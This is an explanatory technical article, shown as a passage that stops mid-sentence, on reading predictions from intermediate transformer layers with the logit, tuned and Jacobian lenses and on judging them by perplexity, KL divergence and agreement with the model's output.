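# Measuring how faithfully intermediate transformer layers are decoded: perplexity, task accuracy and transfer between datasets

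## Decoding an intermediate layer, and what a faithful decoding would be

A transformer language model predicts text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of one. It computes each prediction through a stack of layers, often several dozen, and produces scores over the vocabulary only from the last layer's output. A lens is a decoder that produces such scores from an earlier layer. Researchers use lenses to follow how a prediction forms across the layers and to look for reasoning steps that never appear in the model's output. A lens's readings are easy to over-trust because it returns a ranked list of tokens for any vector it receives, even a random one. Checking a reading requires deciding what it should match: the prediction the model ends up making, the information the layer holds, or the part of that information that later layers use.

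### From hidden state to prediction

The largest version of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, 48 layers and internal vectors of 1,600 numbers. It begins by looking up one such vector for each input token. Each layer then computes an update and adds it to the vector at each position. The vector for one token position after a given layer is the hidden state, and the running sum that every layer reads from and adds to is the residual stream. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) compared the stream to a communication channel because it does no processing of its own and what one layer writes there persists unless a later layer deletes it. Attention heads in each layer copy information from the states of earlier tokens into the state of the current one, so the state at the last word of a question can contain information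 about much earlier words.

Write $h_\ell$ for the state after $\ell$ layers and $F_\ell$ for the update that the next layer adds. Then

$$h_{\ell+1} = h_\ell + F_\ell(h_\ell).$$

The update also depends on the states at earlier positions, which this notation leaves out.

After the last layer, $L$, the model normalises the state. In GPT-2 this means subtracting the average of the 1,600 entries, dividing by their standard deviation, and applying a learned scale and shift to each entry. The unembedding matrix $W_U$, which has one row per vocabulary token, then gives every token a score (a logit), namely the inner product of its row with the normalised state. Softmax turns scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total, so that scores of 2, 1 and 0 become 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Altogether:

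$$p = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(h_L)\big).$$

Because each layer only adds, the final state is any earlier state plus everything that came afterwards:

$$h_L = h_\ell + \sum_{k=\ell}^{L-1} F_k(h_k).$$

The logit lens sets the sum to zero and reads out what remains:

$$\text{LogitLens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(h_\ell)\big).$$

The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist introduced the method in *interpreting GPT* (2020) and tried it on GPT-2. The readings tended to be nonsense in the earliest layers, then guesses of roughly the right part of speech, then good guesses well before the last layer. After "We train GPT-3, an aut", for example, an earlier layer predicted "oreceptor" and later layers predicted "oregressive". *What do your logits know?* (2026) describes such a reading as the model's prediction assuming nothing more enters the residual stream. That description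 is exact, but the assumption is a large one, because the reading is the true output of a different model, one with its last layers removed.

It is not obvious that the logit lens should work. As nostalgebraist pointed out, a model could rotate its vectors arbitrarily at every layer and still compute the same function as GPT-2. The vectors would keep all their information, but the lens would decode them as gibberish. Two features of ordinary transformers work against this. Each layer adds to its input, so a coordinate stays the same if the layer adds nothing to it, and the usual training penalty on large weights favours many small changes over one big one. Elhage and colleagues made a related point, that one could rotate every matrix touching the residual stream without changing the model's behaviour. This joint rotation also rotates the unembedding, so (normalisation aside) it doesn't affect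 the logit lens, whereas changing the coordinates from one layer to the next does.

### Why early layers are hard to read

An early state has the most updates still to come, and treating them as zero is often a poor approximation. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, observed that the later updates may be far from zero on average, and that the network may rely on this average as a constant.

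A teaching page by the Bau Lab at Northeastern University uses the prompt "Miles Davis plays the", which the model completes with "trumpet". Suppose, with invented scores, that the state at some middle layer gives "jazz" a score of 2 and "trumpet" a score of 1, and that the later layers subtract 3 from the score of "jazz" on every input and leave "trumpet" unchanged. The full model ranks "trumpet" first, by 1 to −1, but the logit lens returns "jazz" because it leaves out this constant subtraction, which has nothing to do with Miles Davis.

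The other difficulty is that the coordinates themselves drift. The documentation of FAR and EleutherAI's *Tuned Lens* software puts it geometrically: representations may rotate, shift or stretch from layer to layer. To measure this, Belrose and colleagues computed a covariance matrix for each layer of Pythia 12B, an open model with 12 billion parameters. The matrix records how strongly each pair of coordinates varies together across many tokens. They compared layers by the cosine similarity of these matrices,

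$$\frac{\langle A, B\rangle_F}{\|A\|_F\,\|B\|_F},$$

where the numerator multiplies the two matrices entry by entry and sums the products, and the denominator removes the effect of overall size. The similarity fell smoothly as the layers grew further apart, and the covariance at the final layer often changed sharply from the layers just before it. The final layer is the one whose coordinates the unembedding expects.

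The smooth decline appeared only after they removed two outlier dimensions, whose variance was large enough from layer 4 onwards to dominate the comparison. Such dimensions can hide drift in the others. For example, if two uncorrelated coordinates have variances 4 and 1 at one layer and 1 and 4 at another, the similarity is 8/17, or about 0.47. Adding a third coordinate with variance 100 to both layers raises the similarity above 0.999, although the first two coordinates have changed just as much.

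Outlier dimensions can also distort a lens's output directly through normalisation. In a state with 1,599 entries of size 1 and one entry of size 1,000, the standard deviation is about 25, so dividing by it shrinks each ordinary entry to about 0.04. If the last layers would have removed the large entry before the unembedding, a lens that skips those layers decodes a state with nearly all of its content shrunk close to zero. Similarly extreme entries are common. *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026) recounts earlier findings that a few fixed dimensions reach thousands of times the median magnitude within the first few layers, stay almost unchanged through most of the network, and act as bias terms whose removal makes the model collapse.

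There is some evidence that covariance drift matters for decoding. Belrose and colleagues fitted a correction at one layer of Pythia 12B and applied it at another. Prediction quality fell more when the two layers' covariances were less similar, with a rank correlation of −0.78 between similarity and the loss in quality. Corrections also transferred worse from layers with the outlier dimensions to layers without them than in the opposite direction.

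### Cross-entropy, perplexity and KL divergence

Correcting a lens requires a number to improve, and so does judging one. Three related quantities do most of this work.

Cross-entropy, as used here, is the average negative log-probability that a decoder gives to the token that actually comes next. If a lens gives the true next token probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 at three positions, the negative natural logarithms are 0.69, 1.39 and 2.08, and the cross-entropy is their average, 1.39 nats. (A nat is the unit that goes with natural logarithms. With logarithms to base 2 the same figure is 2 bits.)

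Perplexity is the exponential of the cross-entropy, and lower is better. In the example it is $e^{1.39} = 4$, so the lens's average uncertainty equals that of an even choice among four tokens. A decoder that spread its probability evenly over GPT-2's vocabulary would have a perplexity of 50,257.

KL divergence compares two distributions with each other, with no reference to what the text contains:

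$$D_{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_v p(v)\,\log\frac{p(v)}{q(v)}.$$

The KL divergence from $p$ to $q$ is the expected extra log-loss from using $q$ when tokens follow $p$, and it is zero only when the two are equal. Suppose the model's final distribution $p$ gives "8" a probability of 0.8 and "6" a probability of 0.2, while a lens's distribution $q$ gives each 0.5. The divergence from the model to the lens is $0.8\ln 1.6 + 0.2\ln 0.4$, or about 0.19 nats. Swapping $p$ and $q$ gives about 0.22 nats, so the direction needs to be stated.

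Cross-entropy and KL divergence can rank two lenses differently. If the model gives the true next token a probability of 0.1 and a lens gives it 0.3, the lens has lower cross-entropy than the model at that position, even though its prediction doesn't match the model's.

### The tuned lens

The tuned lens of Belrose and colleagues repairs both faults of the logit lens with one learned map per layer. A vector $b_\ell$ stands in for the average of the missing updates, and a matrix $A_\ell$ translates the coordinates of layer $\ell$ into those of the final layer:

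$$\text{TunedLens}_\ell(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell)\big).$$

The model's own weights stay frozen. Training starts from $A_\ell = I$ and adjusts the map to minimise the expected KL divergence from the model's final distribution to the lens's distribution:

$$\min_{A_\ell,\,b_\ell}\ \mathbb{E}\Big[D_{KL}\big(p\,\|\,\text{TunedLens}_\ell(h_\ell)\big)\Big].$$

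In their set-up, training took 250 optimisation steps of about 262,000 tokens each, using held-out text similar to the model's training data where it was available. Keeping the model's unembedding also reduces the number of learned weights. With GPT-2's dimensions, $A_\ell$ has 2.6 million entries, while learning a new unembedding would require 80 million for each layer.

Belrose and colleagues deliberately trained the tuned lens to match the model's output rather than the true next token. A decoder trained on the true token could lower its loss by learning anything about language by itself, including things the model never computed. Matching the output removes that incentive. The resulting lens has much lower perplexity than the logit lens, and *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) presents affine correction as a standard remedy for drift. But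 this choice of target also makes the tuned lens a tool for predicting the model's final output from each layer, because that is what its training rewards.

### The Jacobian lens

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, proposed a lens with no target distribution at all. A Jacobian is a matrix of derivatives. Here it records how much each entry of a final-layer state changes when one nudges each entry of an earlier state by a tiny amount. The Jacobian lens averages this matrix over a corpus, in their case a thousand prompts resembling pretraining text:

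$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{t,\;t'\ge t,\;\text{prompt}}\left[\frac{\partial h_{L,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right], \qquad \text{JacobianLens}_\ell(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big).$$

The average runs over the position $t$ of the nudge and every position $t'$ from $t$ to the end of the context. A high-ranked word is therefore one that the state tends to make the model produce now or later, and it may not be a candidate for the next token.

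Setting $J_\ell = I$ gives the logit lens. Because each layer adds its update to the residual stream, differentiating $h_L$ with respect to $h_\ell$ at the same position ($t' = t$) gives the identity matrix plus the derivative of all the later updates. The logit lens omits the second term. When $t' > t$, there is no identity term, because information passes between positions only through attention.

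The Jacobian lens formula also has no counterpart to $b_\ell$. It corrects for changed coordinates but not for the constant part of the later updates, which is one reason not to expect it to excel at predicting the next token.

Both fitted lenses multiply the state by a matrix estimated from text, but their readings differ considerably. *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper* (2026), which Anthropic invited, explains the difference by treating the tuned lens as a regression. This description is slightly inexact because the lens's training loss compares distributions, not states, but the argument still applies. A regression captures what usually accompanies a concept by the final layer, including whatever later layers compute from it, while the derivative used by the other lens captures the effect of slightly increasing the concept with everything else held fixed.

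Suppose that "spider" is either absent from a state or present with strength 1, and that a later layer adds "eight" whenever the strength of "spider" exceeds one half. The two are correlated across many texts, so a regression learns to turn "spider" into "eight". The derivative of "eight" with respect to "spider" is zero at both strengths, because a tiny change in strength does not cross the threshold. The Jacobian lens therefore still returns "spider". Real layers are smooth, so the two methods differ less sharply in practice. Gurnee and colleagues nevertheless report the expected pattern: on prompts with an unspoken intermediate step, the tuned lens tends to "skip ahead" to the output.

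The Jacobian lens's readings over roughly the first third of the layers are noisy and mostly uninterpretable, either because the content is not there yet or because the lens fails to find it. *R-lens* (2026) tests these explanations by changing the derivative calculation so that fewer errors build up on the way back through the layers. In one example, a question about the capital of the country where sushi originated, the altered lens returns "Japan" at the word "sushi" at layer 2, while the ordinary lens does not return it until layer 14. At least some of the noise in the early layers therefore comes from the lens.

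### Three things a reading may be faithful to

What a lens should return at a middle layer depends on what counts as a correct reading. Gurnee and colleagues gave Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.5 a riddle that distinguishes the possible meanings. The prompt was "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", and the model answered "8". The word "spider" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. According to Neuronpedia's *Jacobian lens* page, the open model Qwen also answers this question correctly without any written reasoning.

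If the standard is **the model's output**, the lens should return "8", and its whole distribution should be as close as possible to the final one, as measured by KL divergence. A lens that returned "spider" would count as wrong.

If the standard is **the information present at the layer**, "spider" is a good answer, and so is anything else the state holds, which may be a lot. *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper* argues that when a model reads "Michael Jordan", it retrieves basketball, Chicago and much more before any question determines which fact it will need.

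If the standard is **the information the model uses**, a reading has to be confirmed by an intervention. Gurnee and colleagues found "spider" in the Jacobian lens at intermediate layers, replaced that component of the state with the one for "ant", and let the computation continue. The top answer changed from "8" to "6". This showed that something along the "spider" direction affected the answer, which reading the state alone could not have established.

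Published descriptions of the lenses differ on which standard applies. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, describes the logit and tuned lenses as estimates of the likely next token and the Jacobian lens as an account of how a state influences outputs. *PatchLens* (2026) says the logit lens shows what information is present, but warns that it shows neither what the model will output nor what information it uses, because later layers may overwrite a token that ranks first at layer 10, and information that matters downstream may never rank first. The warning is right, but the claim about information present needs the caveat nostalgebraist gave from the start, that token scores reveal only some of what a state contains.

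Information theory makes that caveat precise. Let $Z$ be a fact of interest, such as which animal the riddle describes, and let $H(Z \mid X)$ be the uncertainty about $Z$ that remains once one knows $X$. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) applies a standard inequality to the last state before the output, and it holds for any lens, since a lens computes its scores from the state and its top token from the scores:

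$$H(Z \mid \text{state}) \;\le\; H(Z \mid \text{scores}) \;\le\; H(Z \mid \text{top token}).$$

Each step of decoding can lose information but cannot add any. Suppose a decoder gives two possible answers scores of 2 and 0 when the first is correct, and 2 and 1 when the second is correct. The first answer always ranks top, so the top answer doesn't show which one is correct, but the second score always does. If information is missing from the decoded output, that is therefore only weak evidence that the layer's state lacks it.

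The words "animal that spins webs" already determine the answer, so an unlimited decoder with access to the whole prompt could always work out "spider" on its own. Information can therefore count as present only if it is in a form that a suitably simple decoder can read, and the researcher chooses how simple that decoder must be.

Even a model's own readout can miss information that its hidden states contain. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) examined Pythia models at successive points in training and found that Pythia-6.9B's hidden states encoded whether a sentence's subject was singular or plural before the model's readout expressed it. The difference between the two answers' unembedding rows did not yet point in the direction that encoded this information. In the smaller Pythia-1B, replacing the readout at training step 256 with the one from step 1,000 lowered the next-token loss on the same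 states by 1.50 nats, which divides perplexity by about 4.5. By step 512, the gain had shrunk to 0.15 nats.

A decoding can correctly identify what a state contains and still be a guide to the model's computation in only some tasks. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 passages in Spanish, with different tasks attached. The word "Spanish" appeared in the Jacobian lens at similar rates whichever task the model had. Swapping it for "French" changed the answer when the task was to name the language, and when the task was to name a famous author in that language, the answer changed from García Márquez to Victor Hugo. But when asked to continue the passage, the model wrote fluent Spanish with or without the swap. Continuing in Spanish depends on the language, so the model must also carry that information in some form the swap did not affect.

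*Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* (2026) reports a more extreme case in OLMo-2-1B, a small open model set to predict sequences from a hidden random process. A simple decoder recovers the ideal estimate of the hidden state well, but interventions on that estimate fail entirely. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found mismatches in both directions in image models that count objects. In the final layer, a decoder could recover the count from the states over the objects, but replacing those states did not change the answer. Replacing them in the middle layers flipped the model's prediction, even though the decoder recovered little of the count there.

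## Perplexity on held-out text, layer by layer

The usual first check on a lens is how well its readings predict ordinary text at each layer. The check is easy to run on any text because the correct answers are the tokens that come next. Belrose and colleagues set the pattern for later work by computing one perplexity per layer, which gives a curve that normally falls from the first layer to the last. The curve is easy to misread because a lens can score very badly on a state that holds plenty of information, or fairly well by returning common words whatever the state contains.

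### Computing the curve

The procedure has four steps:

1. Fit the lens on one slice of text and freeze it. (The logit lens has nothing to fit and skips this step.)
2. Run the model on a different slice and keep the hidden state $h_{\ell,t}$ for every layer $\ell$ and position $t$.
3. Decode each state with the lens for its layer, and record the probability $q_\ell$ that the lens gives to the token that actually comes next, $x_{t+1}$.
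4. For each layer, average the negative logarithms of these probabilities over all $N$ positions, exponentiate the average, and plot the result against depth.

In symbols:

$$\text{PPL}_\ell = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\log q_\ell(x_{t+1}\mid h_{\ell,t})\Big).$$

The model's input is always the real text, so a wrong prediction at one position does not affect the next one. The true next token is used only for scoring, not for fitting the tuned lens.

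Belrose and colleagues took the text for both fitting and scoring from the validation set of each model's own pretraining data where they could get it. GPT-2 and the multilingual model BLOOM have no public validation set, so they used the validation portion of the Pile, a large public text collection. The validation set for Meta's OPT models is private, and a member of the OPT team helped them train on it. They joined documents end to end and cut them into chunks of 2,048 tokens. Fitting took 250 steps of $2^{18}$ tokens each, about 65.5 million tokens in total, and scoring used a random sample of 16.4 million. The largest model had 20 billion parameters. Fitting a full set of lenses took under an hour on a machine with eight GPUs.

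A sample of 16.4 million tokens leaves very little sampling error. If the per-token loss has a standard deviation of about 3 nats and we treat the tokens as independent, the standard error of the average is 0.0007 nats. Refitting the lens changes the result by more than that. Pettyjohn, Sakarvadia and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale*, fitted tuned lenses to GPT-2 Small with three random seeds, and the KL divergence from the model at the last layer ranged from 0.039 to 0.049. A gap of 0.01 between two lenses at that layer may therefore be due entirely to random variation in fitting.

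### Reference lines

A perplexity of 200 at layer 6 means little without something to compare it with. Three reference lines make a curve readable.

**The model's own perplexity** on the same text is the natural target. The distance to it is best measured as a difference in cross-entropy, which is the logarithm of the ratio of the two perplexities:

$$\log\frac{\text{PPL}_\ell}{\text{PPL}_{\text{model}}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\log\frac{p(x_{t+1})}{q_\ell(x_{t+1})}.$$

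On this scale, a drop in perplexity from 2,000 to 1,000 is the same improvement as a drop from 20 to 10, so a logarithmic axis suits these plots. The right-hand side resembles the KL divergence from the model to the lens, except that it averages over the tokens in the text, while KL divergence averages over the model's predicted distribution. The two agree when the model's probabilities match the text's, but they can differ in practice.

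**A uniform guess** scores the vocabulary size, which for BLOOM is over 250,000.

**A guess from word frequencies** gives every token its overall share of the text, whatever the context. This line is much lower than the uniform one. Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025), in *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, counted tokens in English Wikipedia with the tokenisers of four models. The ten most frequent tokens made up 23–25% of the text, the next 90 made up 16–20%, the next 900 made up 16–21%, and all the rest 35–40%. Take shares of 24, 18, 19 and 39% and a vocabulary of 50,000. A guess that knows only these four shares, and spreads each one evenly over its group, has a cross-entropy of

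$$0.24\ln\tfrac{10}{0.24}+0.18\ln\tfrac{90}{0.18}+0.19\ln\tfrac{900}{0.19}+0.39\ln\tfrac{49{,}000}{0.39}\approx 8.2\ \text{nats},$$

or a perplexity of about 3,600. A full frequency table would do better still.

The frequency line matters most for the tuned lens, which can approach it without using the hidden state. If the matrix $A_\ell$ were zero, the vector $b_\ell$ alone would produce the same distribution for every input, and training would push that distribution towards the model's average prediction. Tuned-lens readings at early layers look somewhat like this. Gupta and colleagues found that at the first layer of Pythia-6.9B, more than 75% of the top-ranked tokens were among the ten most frequent, compared with about a third of the model's final predictions.

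The informative part of a curve therefore lies between the frequency line and the model's own perplexity. In an invented example, the frequency guess has a perplexity of 2,000, the model 10 and a middle layer 40. In cross-entropy these are 7.6, 2.3 and 3.7 nats, so the lens at that layer has covered about 74% of the distance from frequencies to the finished prediction. Measured from the uniform line, the same layer would score about 84%, because the easy drop from the uniform line to the frequency line would count too.

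### What Belrose and colleagues found

Belrose and colleagues plotted the perplexity of both lenses at each layer for the Pythia models and GPT-NeoX-20B, which share an architecture and training data, and for the GPT-2, GPT-Neo and OPT families. The tuned lens had lower perplexity than the logit lens throughout. In the Pythia plots, its curves also varied less between independently trained models. Predictions tended to converge smoothly on the final output, with perplexity falling at each successive layer.

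They offer a theoretical reason to expect the decline. Let $\mathcal{L}(h)$ be the loss after reading out a state $h$. Expanding it to first order in the updates $F_j$ gives

$$\mathcal{L}(h_L)\approx\mathcal{L}(h_\ell)+\sum_{j=\ell}^{L-1}\Big\langle F_j(h_j),\ \frac{\partial\mathcal{L}(h_j)}{\partial h_j}\Big\rangle.$$

An update lowers the loss when it points against the gradient, which makes its term in the sum negative. Belrose and colleagues measured the cosine between update and gradient in Pythia 6.9B and found it negative at least 95% of the time in every layer. The cosines never exceeded 0.05 in magnitude, but with more than eight million coordinates per vector, only 5% of random vectors gave a cosine below −0.0006. This supports the view that layers gradually improve a prediction, but it does not guarantee that any particular lens will show a falling perplexity curve.

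Replacing any one of the same model's 32 layers with a step that does nothing barely raised the perplexity, except for the first layer, which was crucial. This doesn't show that the logit lens is reliable, because a logit lens at layer 10 removes 22 layers at once.

The logit lens failed on some models. When GPT-Neo-2.7B was prompted with the abstract of the paper that introduced the transformer, the logit lens gave no interpretable predictions before layer 21, whereas the tuned lens did. On BLOOM and the smallest OPT model (125 million parameters), the logit lens's top-ranked token in more than half the layers was often the most recent input token rather than a plausible continuation.

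Belrose and colleagues also tried a more flexible decoder, learning a new unembedding for each layer. This needed considerably more training steps and larger batches than the tuned lens, and it often ended at a worse perplexity.

### Why a lens can score worse than a uniform guess

Cross-entropy has no upper limit, so a lens that is confident and wrong can do worse than a uniform guess. Suppose that at every position a lens gives one token a logit of 20 and every other token in GPT-2's vocabulary a logit of 0. Its loss is almost zero when the favoured token is correct and 20 nats when it is wrong. If the favoured token is correct at 40% of positions, the average loss is 12 nats, for a perplexity of about 163,000. A uniform guess has a loss of 10.8 nats and a perplexity of about 50,000, less than a third of the lens's.

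Lowering the favoured token's score from 20 to 10.4, without changing anything else, reduces the perplexity to about 1,300. The lens is less confident, but its ranking of tokens and the information in the hidden state are the same.

The logit lens is prone to this kind of error because the final normalisation rescales every intermediate state to the size of a final one. Any overlap the state happens to have with the unembedding rows then produces full-sized logits. The constant updates that the lens omits and the outlier dimensions can raise its perplexity further.

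To tell overconfidence from missing information, one can fit a single temperature for each layer and divide all the scores by it before softmax. A large enough temperature makes any distribution nearly uniform, so a lens with a well-chosen temperature cannot do worse than a uniform guess on the text used to choose it. If the perplexity then falls well below the frequency line, the state contained useful information, and the original perplexity was too high to reflect it.

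### Early layers that return the input token

Some models use the same matrix to look up input tokens and to score output tokens, an arrangement called tied embeddings. Before the first layer, the state for an input token $x$ is then that token's own row $e_x$ (leaving aside any position information). Ignoring normalisation, the logit lens gives each token $v$ the score

$$e_v\cdot e_x,$$

which tends to be largest when $v=x$, since a vector usually has a larger inner product with itself than with other vectors of similar length. Text rarely repeats a token immediately, so the lens puts its confidence in almost exactly the wrong place.

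This effect showed up clearly when Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2024), in *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?*, fitted tuned lenses to recurrent networks. They used three Mamba models, with 790 million to 2.8 billion parameters, and a 3-billion-parameter RWKV model. These networks carry a fixed-size summary of earlier text forward from token to token, whereas a transformer can use attention to access all of it. But they also build up a residual stream by adding updates, with normalisation before each one, and the lens requires only this structure. The researchers followed the earlier set-up closely and fitted the lenses on Pile validation text, which suited all the models because each had trained on the Pile.

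The tuned lens again had significantly lower perplexity than the logit lens at each layer, and its perplexity again fell steadily with depth. Under the logit lens, Mamba and RWKV had similar perplexities in the late layers, but Mamba's were much higher in the early layers. Mamba ties its input and output embeddings, unlike the RWKV model.

Fitting reduced the problem but didn't remove it. A tuned lens on the smallest Mamba model (130 million parameters) still returned input tokens in the earliest layers. At every size Paulo and colleagues compared, Mamba's tuned-lens perplexity was higher than that of RWKV and Pythia at the same fraction of depth. They suggest tied embeddings as the cause. This is plausible, but the architectures differ in many other ways, and a clean test would compare two copies of one architecture, with and without tying. Tying alone doesn't make the logit lens fail, since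 GPT-2 also ties its embeddings and was the first model on which the logit lens gave sensible guesses well before the last layer.

In a tied model, high early perplexity may only mean that the layers have not yet overwritten the input, so it is weak evidence that the model forms its predictions later than an untied model does. A lens at layer 0, before any computation, is a useful baseline because it shows how well one can predict the next token from the current token alone.

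### Keeping the last layer

After the logit lens failed on GPT-Neo, nostalgebraist proposed a partial repair, which is to run the model's real last layer on the intermediate state before decoding it:

$$\text{LogitLens}^{\text{ext}}(h_\ell)=\text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(h_\ell+F_{L-1}(h_\ell))\big).$$

The idea makes sense because the coordinates often change sharply at the end of the network, and the last layer can perform part of that change. Belrose and colleagues judged it only partially successful. In the GPT-Neo-2.7B example above, nothing before layer 21 was interpretable even with this fix.

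On BLOOM 560M, the tuned lens had substantially lower perplexity than the logit lens, both with and without the last layer, so fitting a map and keeping the last layer are separate improvements that can be combined. The other experiments kept the last layer for GPT-Neo and left it out for GPT-2, GPT-NeoX-20B, OPT and Pythia.

Any curve needs a note on whether the lens runs the last layer, because this changes what the curve measures. At $\ell=L-1$ the extended lens is the model, so its perplexity equals the model's by construction. Without the last layer, the lens at that depth decodes a state that the last layer has not yet updated. The last layer also contains attention, so running it lets the reading at one position draw on the states at earlier positions. A good score then no longer shows that the information was in the single state under study.

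### Replications on newer models

Work from 2026 has applied the recipe to much newer and larger models, though it mostly reports relatives of perplexity.

The lenses in *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* cover eight models from the Qwen2.5 and OLMo2 families, with 1 to 32 billion parameters. The fitting text came from SlimPajama, a public mixture of web pages, scientific papers, code and reference text. The fitting set had 226 million tokens and the held-out set had 18.7 million. Fitting ran for 500 steps, twice as many as in the original recipe, with $2^{18}$ tokens per step, or about 131 million tokens in total. For the 32B models, this took around four days on two GPUs.

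The final losses on fitting text and held-out text were close at every layer of every model, which shows that the maps did not overfit. These are distillation losses, which measure the distance from the model's distribution, so they do not give perplexity. The other measure was how often the lens's top-ranked token matched the model's final prediction. At layer 1 the rate was about 28 to 33%, although the same work reports roughly 20% for its two 32B models. The logit lens's rate was about 1% in the early layers, 3 to 10% through the middle of the network, and 30 to 50% in the final phase. The gap between the lenses is therefore at least as striking on current models as on older ones.

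*What do your logits know?*, a study from Apple, repeated the original recipe, including its hyperparameters, on three models that accept both images and text: Qwen3-VL-8B, Llama-3.2-11B and LLaVA-7B. It fitted the lenses on the Pile's validation split, scored them on 16.4 million tokens from the test split, and then used them on questions about pictures. The score on the Pile checks that the lenses work on text, but doesn't measure how well they decode states that contain image content.

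Pettyjohn and colleagues followed the same evaluation protocol on GPT-2 Small, but replaced the tuned lens's full matrix with the identity plus a rank-64 correction, which has fewer parameters and acts through only 64 directions. They published the average KL divergence from the model at each layer. These figures convert roughly into perplexity ratios if they are in nats and the model's probabilities match the text's.

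| Layers of GPT-2 Small | KL divergence from the model | Approximate perplexity relative to the model's |
|---|---|---|
| First four, averaged | 1.019 | 2.8 times |
| All twelve, averaged | 0.600 | 1.8 times |
| Last | 0.043 | 1.04 times |

A lens with the full matrix averaged 0.543 over all twelve layers, so the smaller version performed almost as well. Shrinking the correction to rank 8 raised the average to 0.799.

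One of their experiments shows how much these scores depend on improbable tokens. To save memory, they trained a version of the lens to match the model only on its 512 most probable tokens. This made little difference at the last layer, where the divergence was 0.050, but in the first four layers the divergence rose from 1.02 to 1.63. The shortened loss doesn't limit how much probability the lens gives to the other tokens, and whatever it gives them it takes from the likely ones. Late states are less affected because they start out close to the right distribution.

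Pettyjohn and colleagues also fitted 482 lenses to LLaMA-3.3-70B, far beyond the 20B limit of the original work. Their main evidence at that scale comes from applications, such as detecting malicious instructions in prompts.

### Held-out text from the same source

All these studies score a lens on held-out text from the same source as the fitting text. This guards against overfitting, but the risk is modest because every token of fitting text supplies a target probability for each word in the vocabulary. The SlimPajama lenses' nearly equal losses on both slices support this.

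The design cannot detect whether a lens has adapted to the kind of text in its corpus. In the SlimPajama study, the two web-crawl sources supply 87% of the fitting tokens and 86% of the held-out tokens, while Wikipedia supplies about 1% of each. If the lens's loss on Wikipedia were one nat higher, multiplying perplexity there by 2.7, the overall perplexity would rise by only about 1%. Reporting the held-out score for each source separately would expose such a weakness, and scoring on a different corpus is a more demanding test.

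### Comparing models with different tokenisers

Perplexity curves are directly comparable between lenses on the same model, because every lens predicts the same tokens, but not always between models, because their tokenisers can differ. Perplexity is an average per token, and a tokeniser that cuts text into larger pieces gives the model fewer but harder predictions to make.

Take a passage of 1,000 bytes. One model's tokeniser cuts it into 250 tokens, and a lens on that model has a cross-entropy of 3 nats per token. Another tokeniser cuts the same passage into 200 tokens, and the lens there has a cross-entropy of 3.75 nats. The perplexities are 20 and 43, which looks like a large difference. Yet both lenses lose 750 nats over the whole passage. Bits per byte removes the discrepancy by dividing the total loss by the length of the raw text:

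$$\text{bits per byte}=\frac{\text{number of tokens}}{\text{number of bytes}}\times\frac{\text{cross-entropy in nats}}{\ln 2}.$$

Both lenses come out at 1.08.

A larger vocabulary can raise perplexity even when the number of tokens stays the same. *Unigram-Normalized Perplexity as a Language Model Performance Measure with Different Vocabulary Sizes* (2020) gives the example of splitting one vocabulary item into two more specific ones whose probabilities add up to the original's. The model then has to make a finer distinction, so its perplexity goes up. The paper proposes dividing the model's perplexity by that of a model based only on word frequencies. In the invented example above, where the lens scored 40 and the frequency guess 2,000, the normalised perplexity would be 0.02. A larger vocabulary raises both figures, so much of the effect cancels.

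### Which tokens improve

Two lenses can have the same perplexity even when their predictions are very different, because perplexity depends only on the average loss over all tokens. Suppose half the tokens in a text are function words and punctuation, such as "the", "of" and commas, and half are content words. A lens with an average loss of 1 nat on the first half and 7 nats on the content words has a perplexity of about 55. A lens with average losses of 3 and 5 nats has the same perplexity, though it is much better at predicting the content words, which carry most of the meaning.

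In real models, predictions of function words tend to settle at earlier layers than predictions of content words. Gupta and colleagues measured the first layer at which the tuned lens ranks the model's final prediction top. In Pythia-6.9B and Llama3-8B, which both have 32 layers, this happened around layer 5 on average for determiners such as "the", and close to layer 20 for nouns, verbs and adjectives. At layer 10, the lens's top token was almost twice as likely to match the final prediction when that prediction was a function word or punctuation mark. An early drop in a perplexity curve may therefore come largely from function words and punctuation, with little change yet in the predictions that an investigator cares about.

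A token's position within a name or phrase also affects how early it can be decoded. When Pythia-6.9B recalled facts whose answers were three tokens long, the first token reached the top rank around layer 27 on average, the second around layer 20 and the third around layer 12. Later tokens are easier to predict because the earlier ones are already in the text, as with "City" after "New York". A researcher can average the losses recorded in step 3 separately for function words, content words and later parts of names without running the model again.

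## Agreement with the model's own output

Perplexity measures how well a lens predicts the text, so a lens can score well even when its predictions differ from the model's. Measuring fidelity to the model's output requires comparing the lens's distribution with the model's final distribution on the same input. The two measures usually agree because the model itself predicts text well. They differ where the model is wrong, and investigators often want to explain those predictions.

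### How a lens can beat the model and still misreport it

Take a vocabulary of two tokens, "yes" and "no", and a text in which "yes" comes next at two positions in a row. The model gives "yes" a probability of 0.9 at the first position and 0.1 at the second. A lens gives it 0.5 both times. Their perplexities are

$$\text{model: } e^{-(\ln 0.9+\ln 0.1)/2}\approx 3.33,\qquad \text{lens: } e^{-(\ln 0.5+\ln 0.5)/2}=2.0.$$

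The lens wins because the model's confident mistake at the second position costs 2.30 nats, while an even guess costs only 0.69. Yet the KL divergence from the model to the lens is the same at both positions:

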